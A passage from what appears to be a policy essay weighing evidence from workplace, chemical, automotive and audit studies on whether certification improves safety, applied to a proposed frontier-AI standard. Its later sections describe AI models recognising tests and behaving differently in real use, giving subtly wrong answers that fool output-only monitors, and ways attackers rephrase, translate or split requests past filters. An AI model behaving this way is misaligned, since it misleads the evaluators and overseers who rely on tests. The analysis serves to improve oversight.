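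Instrumental variables are meant to deal with that problem. The researcher looks for something that makes a firm more likely to join a scheme but affects its safety only through membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give an example in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining an environmental scheme becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's Louisiana plant may then join for reasons unrelated to conditions there, which makes it a fairer test of membership. The method fails if Dow also copies the New Jersey equipment to Louisiana.

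All three methods usually produce an average, which can hide a capping effect. To find one, a researcher would have to sort firms by their safety record before certification and follow the best of them. The researcher would also need to compare them with uncertified firms whose records were equally good, because a factory that had no injuries last year will probably have some this year by chance, whether or not it is certified. Few published studies make this comparison.

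### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001, introduced in 1999 and later the basis for ISO 45001, requires a firm to identify hazards, assess the risks and measure how well its controls work. The most favourable large study is *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024). They linked certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Combining matching with difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification then cut the number of cases by 20 percent, and cut cases serious enough to move a worker to another job or restrict the work by 24 percent.

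The typical certified workplace was ahead of its peers and still improved, which is the opposite of a capping effect. Some workplaces could have gotten worse, though, because the 20 percent is an average.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, reached a similar result for whole companies. They searched for certificates among 8,477 listed American manufacturers and compared each of the 211 certified companies they could use with about 28 others of similar size and profitability in the same industry. Two years before certification, the 211 had 0.089 safety violations per 10,000 employees, against 0.641 in their industries. By the year of certification, they had improved significantly more than their controls. The gains were larger at companies that spent heavily on research or employed many workers relative to their assets, which Lo and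 colleagues treat as signs of complex operations.

That last finding is mildly encouraging for AI, where developers spend heavily on research, but the measure of safety is weak. Only violations that inspectors find are recorded, so a company that is inspected less often will look safer. The team lacked the resources to collect safety records for every listed firm, so they chose the controls by profitability rather than by safety record. They also counted a company as certified from its first certificate, which might cover only part of its operations. They checked that the companies' safety had not already been improving unusually fast in the year before the study period. This makes a pre-existing trend less likely, but new management could still have launched a safety campaign and the certification together.

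The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, followed 805 certified workplaces and 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident was 14 percent lower at the certifying workplaces two years before certification and 15 percent lower three years after it, so the gap barely changed. The rate for all reportable accidents didn't improve relative to the uncertified workplaces either.

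A small sample is unlikely to explain this. If certification had cut severe accidents by 20 percent, as in the American estimate for all cases, the certified workplaces' risk would have dropped from 86 percent of the controls' to about 69 percent. The Danish estimate was 85 percent, and 69 is below its margin of error of 75 to 97. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that the workplaces might have improved while preparing for the audit. But Lo and colleagues report that preparing for such certificates usually takes 6 to 18 months, so a gap that existed two years beforehand looks more like selection.

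The results may differ between the two countries because American sites had more left to fix, and a management system adds less where employers already manage safety well. Neither result suggests that certified workplaces let their standards drop. The certified Danish workplaces kept their lead for three years, so they improved or worsened at about the same pace as uncertified ones.

Smaller studies mostly show how easily a sample of a few firms can mislead. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) compared three certified and three uncertified companies in one Iranian province from 1999 to 2009. At one certified company, average injuries per 100 employees fell from 15.9 before certification to 4.9 afterwards. At the other two, the rates were about 4 and 3 before certification and stayed at about those levels. Across all six companies, certification had no significant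 effect.

The company that improved had by far the worst record, but its injury rate had already dropped from 20.3 to 15.9 in the two years before the certification year, and it dropped to 9.4 during that year. Ghahramani and Summala also suspected that departments had failed to report some injuries, perhaps deliberately after certification. With only three certified companies, either the earlier decline or underreporting could explain the whole result, which otherwise seems to show that the standard helps poor performers and has little effect on good ones. Other small studies that Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues reviewed also had mixed results. Accidents fell at certified firms in samples of 149 Spanish and 37 Croatian companies, but not at four Colombian petrochemical companies.

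Together, the workplace studies make it plausible that certification modestly raises safety effort and unlikely that it generally caps that effort. Two features of workplace safety limit how far these findings apply to AI. First, OHSAS 18001 has no numerical pass mark to which firms could reduce their effort, because it requires each firm to keep improving on its own record. Second, employers pay for a large share of the harm from workers' injuries through compensation claims, insurance premiums and lost working days, whether or not they are certified. A frontier developer may pay for very little of the harm when someone uses its model to attack third parties.

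### Certificates for quality and the environment

ISO 9001 is a quality standard whose purpose isn't worker safety, so it offers an indirect test of whether certification draws attention away from work that the audit leaves out. If employees had to neglect safety to keep up with quality paperwork, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers neglect whatever the exam omits, injuries should have risen.

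*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted ISO 9001. Total injury costs did not fall, which would fit a drop in minor injuries with little change in expensive ones. Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors had faster growth in sales and pay. Well-run companies may be more likely both to survive and to adopt standards, and matching would not correct for this if the data did not measure how well companies were run. Still, the study is useful evidence against the idea that audited work always crowds out unaudited work. The two may have helped each other, since factory staff who write down procedures to prevent defects may also notice dangerous steps.

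The best-known American studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, found that certified facilities improved their environmental performance (Potoski and Prakash, 2005; Toffel, 2006; both cited in Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Toffel found a greater benefit among early adopters. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point to a study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec in which certified mills polluted more than comparable ones. Selection is a serious problem here too. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues report that European companies in the more polluting sectors were six times as likely to adopt the EU's own environmental scheme, which resembles ISO 14001.

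A company that certifies before anyone demands it, as Toffel's early adopters did, probably wants the management system, while one that certifies because its customers insist may want only the certificate. Anthropic obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate early, before anyone demanded it. If the White House or a large customer pressed every developer to certify at once, results from early adopters would not reliably predict how reluctant developers would behave.

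### Responsible Care before outside audits

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to what the AI companies are planning, because an industry association wrote the rules for its own members. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, responded with codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other matters, and made them a condition of membership. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. For more than a decade the programme had no outside certification and no penalty for failure, and the Council never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

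Outsiders had trouble confirming that members kept their promises. The codes required companies to make their environmental and safety policies public, so in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities to ask nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, after the Council had introduced reviews by industry peers, a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

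Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the first large statistical test in 2000, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Members polluted more than comparable non-members and were cutting their emissions more slowly. The second finding is less secure, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this comparison relied on the few plants that joined or left during the period.

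Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to improve on earlier work with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their instruments for participation in Responsible Care were the pressures on a company's other plants and the company's membership in the industry association before the program existed. A company that had already joined for the lobbying or publicity became subject to the environmental codes when the program began, so its membership is weaker evidence of its attitude to pollution.

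Before this correction, members' plants appeared to release about 24 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants. The correction reduced the gap to about 5 percent, with a margin of error from 2 percent less pollution to 12 percent more. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from selection, because companies that found it hard to cut pollution had been keener to join. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, the programme cut pollution by only 2 percent. A later analysis of 3,278 plants found that membership had raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent.

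They also came closer than anyone else to testing whether good performers relax. They let the effect of membership vary with how much a plant had polluted in the past, and found that clean members did worse than equally clean plants outside the programme, while some of the dirtiest members improved a little. Among the members' yearly records, 2,459 showed a statistically significant increase in pollution due to membership and 77 showed a significant decrease. The model implies that if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined, 377 would have polluted significantly more and 17 significantly less.

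This is the best statistical evidence for a capping effect, and it fits the theory that a certification shared by good and mediocre firms removes the reward for being good. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that companies may have used membership as a substitute for cutting pollution, or that regulators may have watched members less closely. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, the second of which would resemble a partial liability shield.

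However, Responsible Care had no auditor or pass mark in those years, so the result concerns an unverified promise. The White House commitment at least calls for an external auditor, though nothing enforces it. A similar decline could happen under an audited standard only if the auditor missed it or the standard allowed it. Pollution per employee is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when a plant automates and sheds workers, even if the plant pollutes no more per tonne produced. None of the other measures the researchers tried showed a reduction due to membership.

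According to Li and colleagues, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in a separate paper that members had significantly fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. Bhopal probably explains why the results for accidents differed from those for routine emissions. An explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, so members had a reason to prevent explosions and to press one another to do the same, while routine emissions attract much less attention. Self-regulation by AI companies might likewise work better for failures the public can see, such as a chatbot that harms a child, than for risky experiments inside a laboratory.

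### When certification became compulsory

King later credited the research with helping to change the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry first resisted the findings, then replaced the initiative's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor, renewed every three years. This gave researchers a rare chance to study what auditing adds to an existing scheme.

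Adding third-party certification appears to have had very little effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change, with non-members as controls, and found no discernible effect on average. An earlier draft had pointed to a reduction that does not appear in the published results. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010.

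King is more optimistic. He and his colleagues found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But the audits may have made no difference, because many other things changed in the industry over those years. Li and colleagues report that by 2002 government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements and companies were starting to distance themselves from the programme. Auditing whether a firm does what the law already requires adds little. The auditors also examined management systems, not emissions.

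The accident result is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. The 2014 version of the study covered 1,460 facilities over 16 years, but they had only 150 accidents in total. A member facility had an accident in about 0.8 percent of years. At that rate, the 445 member facilities would have had roughly 22 accidents in the six years after certification became compulsory. Preventing a quarter of them would have reduced the count by five or six, but a count of that size typically varies by about five through chance alone. The study could therefore have missed a worthwhile improvement in safety or an equally large decline.

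Another explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that chemical companies had enough reason to prevent accidents without an auditor. If so, certification would help mainly where a voluntary scheme is failing. The emissions study counts against this view, because Responsible Care was failing on pollution and certification still made no measurable difference.

### Nuclear operators and financial advisers

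Supporters of self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects its members' plants and presses the weaker ones to improve. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it a success in a 1994 study and, as Li and colleagues note, attributed that success to the threat of sanctions from the government regulator. A utility that ignored the institute risked penalties from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

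It also helped that there were few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and under the September plan the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no regulator behind it. INPO's record is therefore a better argument for a supervised body than for the one the three companies are planning. The record also lacks a control group, because practically every operator joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that near-universal membership is normal in concentrated industries and makes the effect of a scheme hard to identify.

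FINRA, the model for the planned Authority, has compulsory membership and government supervision. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined the disciplinary records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

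Nobody can tell from these figures whether advisers would behave worse without FINRA, because there is no comparable group that it does not oversee. The figures do show that a good deal of repeat misconduct can occur among advisers registered with a supervised self-regulator, even when customers can look up their records. Many of the customers who were harmed presumably never looked. An AI certificate would offer no better protection if the certifier kept renewing it after serious violations, or if buyers checked only that it existed.

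### A handful of developers and very rare disasters

Frontier AI would be far harder to study than chemical plants. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of a decade without one is about 60 percent. If certification halved each developer's risk, that chance would rise to 78 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the standard worked, and a single catastrophe would not prove that it had failed.

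Researchers would have to count smaller events, such as security breaches, failed safeguards, and models that act against instructions in testing. The new reporting laws will produce some of this information, but the counts will be hard to interpret. Reported incidents could rise after certification because a developer has started looking harder for problems, which would be good news. They could also fall because staff stop reporting in order to protect the certificate, as Ghahramani and Summala suspected in Iran. Minor incidents may also be a poor guide to catastrophic ones, since ISO 9001 lowered injury rates slightly without lowering the cost of injuries.

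A control group would be just as hard to find. If the leading developers all join a scheme in the same month, anything else that changes that year, such as a new model generation or a lawsuit, will look like an effect of certification. The Authority's first round would leave out Meta, but Meta is only one company, and its business and attitude to safety are too different to show what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done uncertified. Matching can't fix this because it requires similar uncertified companies, and there are none.

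We therefore have to rely more on the older evidence, which suggests different expectations for different developers. A company with weak safety practices might improve somewhat under an outside audit, as many certified workplaces seem to have done. The experience of clean chemical plants gives some reason to expect a company already above the standard to reduce its safety effort, though the workplace studies do not. Frontier developers resemble the chemical plants in what is probably the most important respect, which is that outsiders would bear most of the harm. But employees, journalists and rivals watch frontier developers more closely, which might make it harder for a leading developer to cut back unnoticed.

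Certifiers could help researchers get better evidence by randomly choosing which areas of each developer's safety work to audit in depth each year and announcing the choice in advance. Researchers could then check the developer's records to see whether staff and computing power moved from the unaudited areas to the audited ones. Five companies with ten areas each would give researchers fifty cases a year to compare, without leaving any company outside the scheme.

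## Field studies of symbolic adoption and of building to the test

Statistical comparisons treat certified firms alike, although one may have reorganised its work around the standard while another only wrote manuals. Adopting the visible form of a standard without changing daily practice is called symbolic adoption. Through interviews and surveys at certified firms, researchers have found a good deal of it, along with some conditions that make it less common. Paperwork does much less to help a firm pass a test of the product itself, such as a crash test, but a manufacturer can still build for the test and neglect whatever it leaves out.

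### Why organisations separate policy from practice

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation: organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not these improve the work. A company with a recognised safety procedure looks responsible to customers, investors and officials, and can more easily defend itself against a claim of negligence. It gains support and is more likely to survive even if the procedure achieves nothing.

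But general procedures often fit particular jobs badly. Enforcing them strictly slows the work, and measuring the results carefully would reveal the poor fit. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations avoid this problem by "decoupling", or keeping the formal structure while letting staff do the work in their own way. Managers inspect little, set vague goals, delegate to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. For example, a hospital tracks treatments and tries to ignore cure rates, and a defence contractor may get paid for following agreed procedures even if its product doesn't work.

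All of this can happen without anyone lying. Managers assume that employees are doing their jobs properly, outsiders assume the same about managers, and everyone overlooks the odd anomaly. Committed staff also solve problems informally, sometimes by breaking the rules. So an auditor who found that nobody at an AI company used the certified management system could conclude that the certificate was uninformative, but not that the company neglected safety, because its researchers might be doing excellent work outside the system.

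Meyer and Rowan mentioned in passing that organisations often fail to carry out their decisions, and that the decisions they do carry out have uncertain consequences. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later treated these as separate problems, which they called policy-practice and means-ends decoupling. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its usefulness to bioweapon makers, then skips the test when a rival launches early. That is policy-practice decoupling, and an auditor can catch it by comparing the test records with the release date. Means-ends decoupling occurs if the developer runs every promised test on schedule but uses questions that no real attacker would ask, which makes the tests useless even though the records are perfect. Stricter auditing would stop the developer skipping tests, but it could make the useless tests a bigger problem because staff would spend even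 more time on them.

Meyer and Rowan expected symbolic adoption to be common where outsiders can't judge an organisation's output. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't discredit a high school graduate as easily. Meyer and Rowan grouped research and development units with schools, as organisations whose output is hard to judge. A frontier developer's output is only partly like this, because its customers find out every day whether the model writes good code, but almost none of them can tell whether it makes a pandemic more likely. On this theory, one company could manage its product tightly and its catastrophic risks loosely. The paper illustrates its argument with examples but gives no estimate of how often decoupling happens.

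### Inside certified plants

Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, looked for such behaviour by interviewing people at nine Canadian organisations certified to the environmental standard. The interviews showed that adoption tended to produce ceremonial activity designed to give a superficial impression of conformity. Boiral asks in the subtitle whether the standard is "a rational myth", Meyer and Rowan's term for a procedure that people accept as the sensible way to reach a goal without checking that it works. Nine organisations are too few to show how common the problem is, but interviews can reveal whether people use the procedures once the auditor has gone, which emissions data can't.

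Chinese suppliers appear to have been more calculating. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, and the penalties they expected from them. A supplier has good reason to follow the standard every day if its main buyer visits the factory and might cancel the contract. If the buyer only asks for a copy of the certificate, the supplier can save money by following the standard just before the audit and still hold the same certificate.

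Meyer and Rowan describe people who mostly act in good faith, while Christmann and Taylor describe managers weighing costs. These problems need different remedies. A calculating firm will respond to more frequent checks and larger penalties, but a firm that sincerely believes its procedures work would pass the extra checks without learning whether it is right. It needs evidence about results.

If implementation varies this much, an average across certified firms will be hard to interpret. Aravind and Christmann (2011), cited by Ferron Vilchez (2016) among the criticisms of symbolic adoption, found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 did not differ significantly as a group from uncertified ones in environmental performance. Those that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified facilities, while those that had implemented it poorly did about as well as uncertified ones.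 If a third of certified plants cut pollution by 12 percent and the rest changed nothing, the average cut would be 4 percent, which a study could easily miss.

The result doesn't prove that thorough implementation reduced pollution, because selection is as much a problem among certified firms as between certified and uncertified ones. If certification had led poor implementers to relax, they should have performed worse than uncertified plants, but Aravind and Christmann found no significant difference. An empty certificate may therefore mislead outsiders without lowering safety effort. It would lower effort if customers or officials had been pressing the firm to improve and stopped when they saw the certificate.

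An AI developer's customers would probably monitor only the parts of a standard that protect them, such as the rules on data protection. The developer could formally adopt the parts on catastrophic risk without putting them into practice.

### Promises under a regulator's eye

Government can monitor risks that customers ignore. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to looking for their own violations and reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces fines for companies that do so. Short and Toffel examined whether these facilities' compliance improved.

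Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Rees thought self-regulation by American nuclear operators had worked because a government regulator backed it. The second finding doesn't necessarily contradict this, because routine inspection of a whole industry is different from a warning that prompts one company to make a promise. Companies that promise only after a warning are probably less sincere to begin with, so the finding needn't mean that the threat made them behave worse.

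Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations. This complicates the argument that a compulsory AI standard would reach the developers doing the least on safety. If those developers resemble these facilities, they would also be the least likely to comply, so regulators would have to watch them more closely than the rest.

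Surveillance of frontier developers may also achieve less than surveillance of factories. Air inspectors can compare a plant's records with a legal limit, but even a diligent inspector under the state laws on frontier AI could mostly enforce only what the developer chose to promise.

Internal commitment is the hardest condition for an outsider to observe, because every company claims to have it. Work a company did before anyone demanded it is better evidence than a statement of values. The car industry is a good example.

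### A crash test on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research body funded by insurers. It crashes cars, which it usually buys from dealers, and publishes the ratings. It can't ban a car or shield its maker from a lawsuit, so its influence comes from customers and publicity.

In 1995 the institute started rating cars on a test in which 40 percent of the car's front struck a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Over the following years almost every new model came to earn the top rating, "good". The improvement carried over to real crashes. In head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, the driver of a car rated good was 46 percent less likely to die than the driver of a car rated poor.

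In 2009 IIHS researchers examined why people still died in cars rated good. Nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in the front seats involved only a corner of the car. The beams that absorb a frontal impact lie further in, so a corner impact can miss them and drive the wheel back towards the driver's feet. In 2012 the institute introduced the small-overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour.

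The first eleven cars it tested were midsize luxury and near-luxury models. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The poor ones included models from Mercedes, Audi and Lexus. Volvo's S60 was rated good. Volvo had been running its own small-overlap tests since the late 1980s, more than twenty years before a rating depended on them. The other carmakers presumably had the engineering skill to do the same but less reason to do it.

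Carmakers caught up quickly once the ratings appeared. By 2016 thirteen of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. This is stronger evidence that standards raise safety effort than most comparisons of certified firms provide, because the redesigns followed the new test closely and the institute measured the cars directly.

In 2016 the institute's engineers took seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough to earn a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. When the engineers removed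 the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on their two sides. Other models looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger less well than the driver.

The institute wasn't surprised. It had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car on the road has a driver. But the choice shows how narrowly the rating raised safety effort. The company left a nearly identical danger on the passenger side of the same car because no rating depended on it.

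This isn't evidence of a capping effect. Nobody had systematically tested the passenger's side before 2012, so there is no sign that carmakers weakened it to pay for improvements to the driver's side. Without the test, most of them would probably have continued to neglect both sides. This suggests that for AI, a narrow standard is better than no standard, provided people don't mistake the rating for a judgement of overall safety.

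The institute responded with a passenger-side test. In the first ratings, published in 2017, ten of thirteen midsize cars were rated good. It then found the same pattern in the back seat. In cars built from 2007 onwards, the risk of a fatal injury was 46 percent higher for a belted passenger in the back than for one in the front, mainly because airbags and better seat belts had made the front safer. In 2022 the institute added a back-seat dummy to its older frontal test. Of the first fifteen small sport utility vehicles tested, two were rated good and nine poor.

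The institute introduced the small-overlap test seventeen years after its original frontal ratings, and took another five years to rate the passenger's side. A frontier developer may release a dozen models in five years. The institute could also learn from crash records, since tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year and the police write a report on each fatal crash. An AI certifier would have no such record of catastrophes, so it would have to search for the weaknesses in its own test.

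### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

European car emissions testing shows what can happen when governments rely on a test for years without correcting it. Until 2017, a car's official carbon dioxide figure came from a laboratory cycle of about twenty minutes, with gentle acceleration and long stretches at constant speed. Carmakers prepared the test cars themselves and could fully charge the battery, leave out heavy optional equipment and exploit every tolerance in the rules, mostly without breaking them. Taxes in many countries depended on the official figure, and from 2009 European law set binding targets for each carmaker's fleet.

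The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with the fuel that drivers used. Cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. Over that period, the official average for new cars fell from roughly 170 grams per kilometre to 120. Adjusting for the gap gives on-road averages of about 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a fall of about 15 grams compared with the official 50.

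The fifteen-gram reduction is real, and the targets may well have caused some of it. But carmakers found it cheaper to improve the test result than to improve the car by the same amount, and the gap between official and actual emissions grew as more money depended on the test. Unlike the neglect of the passenger seat, this gap also made the measure unreliable, so a government that used the official figures would have believed its climate policy was working more than three times as well as it was.

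Nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, were worse. When the same group gathered road measurements of fifteen modern diesel cars in 2014, their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the European limit, although each model had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen had gone further and installed software that recognised the test cycle, ran the emission controls fully in the laboratory and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. The fraud was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them around California.

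From 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a nitrogen oxide test on the road and replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one. According to the same research group's German data, the new cycle reduced the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions to about 8 percent in 2018, but the gap had grown to about 14 percent by 2022. The better test made official figures more accurate for several years, but carmakers then seem to have begun building to that test too.

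### The untested side of AI safety

Some parts of AI safety can already be tested, like the driver's side of the car. A developer can measure how often its model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests, how often known tricks for evading its safeguards succeed, and how many hacking exercises it completes. If a standard set a pass mark for these measures, developers below it would probably improve within a model generation or two, as the carmakers did.

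A model's behaviour outside the test is more like emissions on the road. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that models now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars do this, but a model can acquire the habit without anyone intending it if its developer trains it mainly on artificial scenarios and rewards good behaviour there. Further training on similar scenarios might then improve the test result and also make the model better at recognising tests. Work on the measured behaviour would then make the unmeasured behaviour worse, whereas reinforcing one side of a car doesn't weaken the other.

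Testing in real use worked for nitrogen oxides and could help with AI models. Auditors could examine a sample of what a model did for actual customers, with private details removed, or hide their tests among ordinary requests. But dangerous requests are harder to sample than emissions. A diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, so a few hours of driving are enough to detect them. A model may handle a billion harmless requests for each one that could help to kill thousands of people, so a sample of normal use would reveal common faults, such as bad medical advice, but would probably contain no attempt at a biological weapon.

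Even the parts of safety that tests measure are measured less reliably for AI than for cars. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Chouldechova and others on the attack success rate, the share of attempts to evade a model's safeguards that work. Differences in that rate often come from how researchers measured it and have little to do with the attacks. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success. A tester who tries each harmful request once will report a rate of about 5 percent, while one who tries each request ten times and counts it as a success if any attempt works will report about 40 percent for the same model. A certifier would have to fix the number of attempts, but real attackers would not keep to that number.

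Tests can also overstate a model's danger. Panfilov and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes appear to comply with a harmful request but give a subtly wrong answer. These answers fooled every monitor the researchers tried that judges a model by its output alone. A test using such a monitor would count these answers as harmful and reward a developer for replacing them with plain refusals, whether or not that made anyone safer.

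Whether a developer's response to a test protects against untested dangers depends on what the developer changes. Suppose the test consists of 500 requests for help with dangerous pathogens. A developer could add a filter that blocks requests resembling those 500, or it could remove the most dangerous material from the training data. Either would raise the score. The filter might fail when an attacker rephrases the question, writes in another language or splits the task among several conversations, whereas a model that never learned the material would have less to reveal in each case. The filter is far cheaper, and a pass mark gives the developer no reason to remove the material instead. A certifier could provide a reason by testing rephrased and translated versions of the requests that the developer had never seen.

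That requires outsiders to know what the developer tested and trained on, and they mostly don't. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that no major developer adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its test data, so a high score may partly reflect training on the test material. They describe an "evidential inversion" in which the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. When a developer states that outside testers found its model gave no worrying help with weapons, it almost never publishes the test procedure or explains its choice of threshold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as unusually good disclosure, but outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety findings.

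They want scientific conferences to require authors to publish their tests or, if publication would be dangerous, to show them to a confidential panel. Authors who could do neither would have to make weaker claims. The proposal would expose useless tests that an auditor checking only records would pass. In certification, though, publishing a test has a drawback that it doesn't have in an ordinary scientific paper, because every developer learns what to build for. A confidential panel avoids most of this problem if it keeps the questions from developers as well as the public.

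Other safety work has no agreed test. Nobody knows how to score a search for dangers that no one has yet imagined, or a management's willingness to cancel a profitable release. Tests before release also provide little information about what a model does inside the company, where staff may have been using it for months. A standard can cover these things only by prescribing procedures, such as a committee, a budget or a written plan for halting training. The risk is that companies follow these procedures for the auditor's benefit, as Boiral found in Canada. Frontier AI developers may therefore build to the test where good tests exist and adopt the standard symbolically where they don't, which is the case for much of the work against the worst risks.

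Unannounced checks would help with both problems if the penalties were large enough. Suppose ten areas of safety work each cost a developer $5 million a year, and an auditor examines one of them, chosen at random on the day. A developer that neglects one area saves $5 million and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, so it will do the work only if the penalty exceeds $50 million. If the auditor examines two areas, the threshold falls to $25 million. If one of the ten areas were a research programme costing $200 million a year, the penalty for neglecting it would have to exceed $2 billion under a single random check. Losing a voluntary certificate is unlikely to cost a leading developer anywhere near that much, and the maximum fine for a violation under California's law is $1 million.

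## Experiments and failures that test the certifiers

Random checks deter a developer only if the assessor reports what it finds. Suppose 60 of 100 companies meet a standard. If assessors fail the other 40, every certified company complies. If they pass half of those 40, one in four certified companies doesn't comply. If they pass everyone, buyers learn nothing from the certificate.

When a company chooses and pays its assessor, the assessor may lose that client by giving a bad report, and may lose others once they hear about it. A false pass hurts the assessor only if somebody discovers the error and penalises it. Theory predicts that companies will look for lenient certifiers, and an experiment in India measured what happens when a government stops them.

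### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors, whom the factories hired and paid, visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent their readings to the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the Board recertified auditors every two years, no auditor could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

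Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half of the plants at random, which removes the selection effects that weaken most studies of certification. For two years, each chosen plant had to accept an auditor the researchers picked by lottery. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these "back-checks" showed them to be. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

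The colleges also back-checked plants that had stayed under the old system and found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits. The auditors had reported about 85 percent, so at least a third of the passes were false. For airborne particles, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Auditors had apparently written down figures that would pass without attracting attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits showed, perhaps because making up an unremarkable number was cheaper than documenting a good one.

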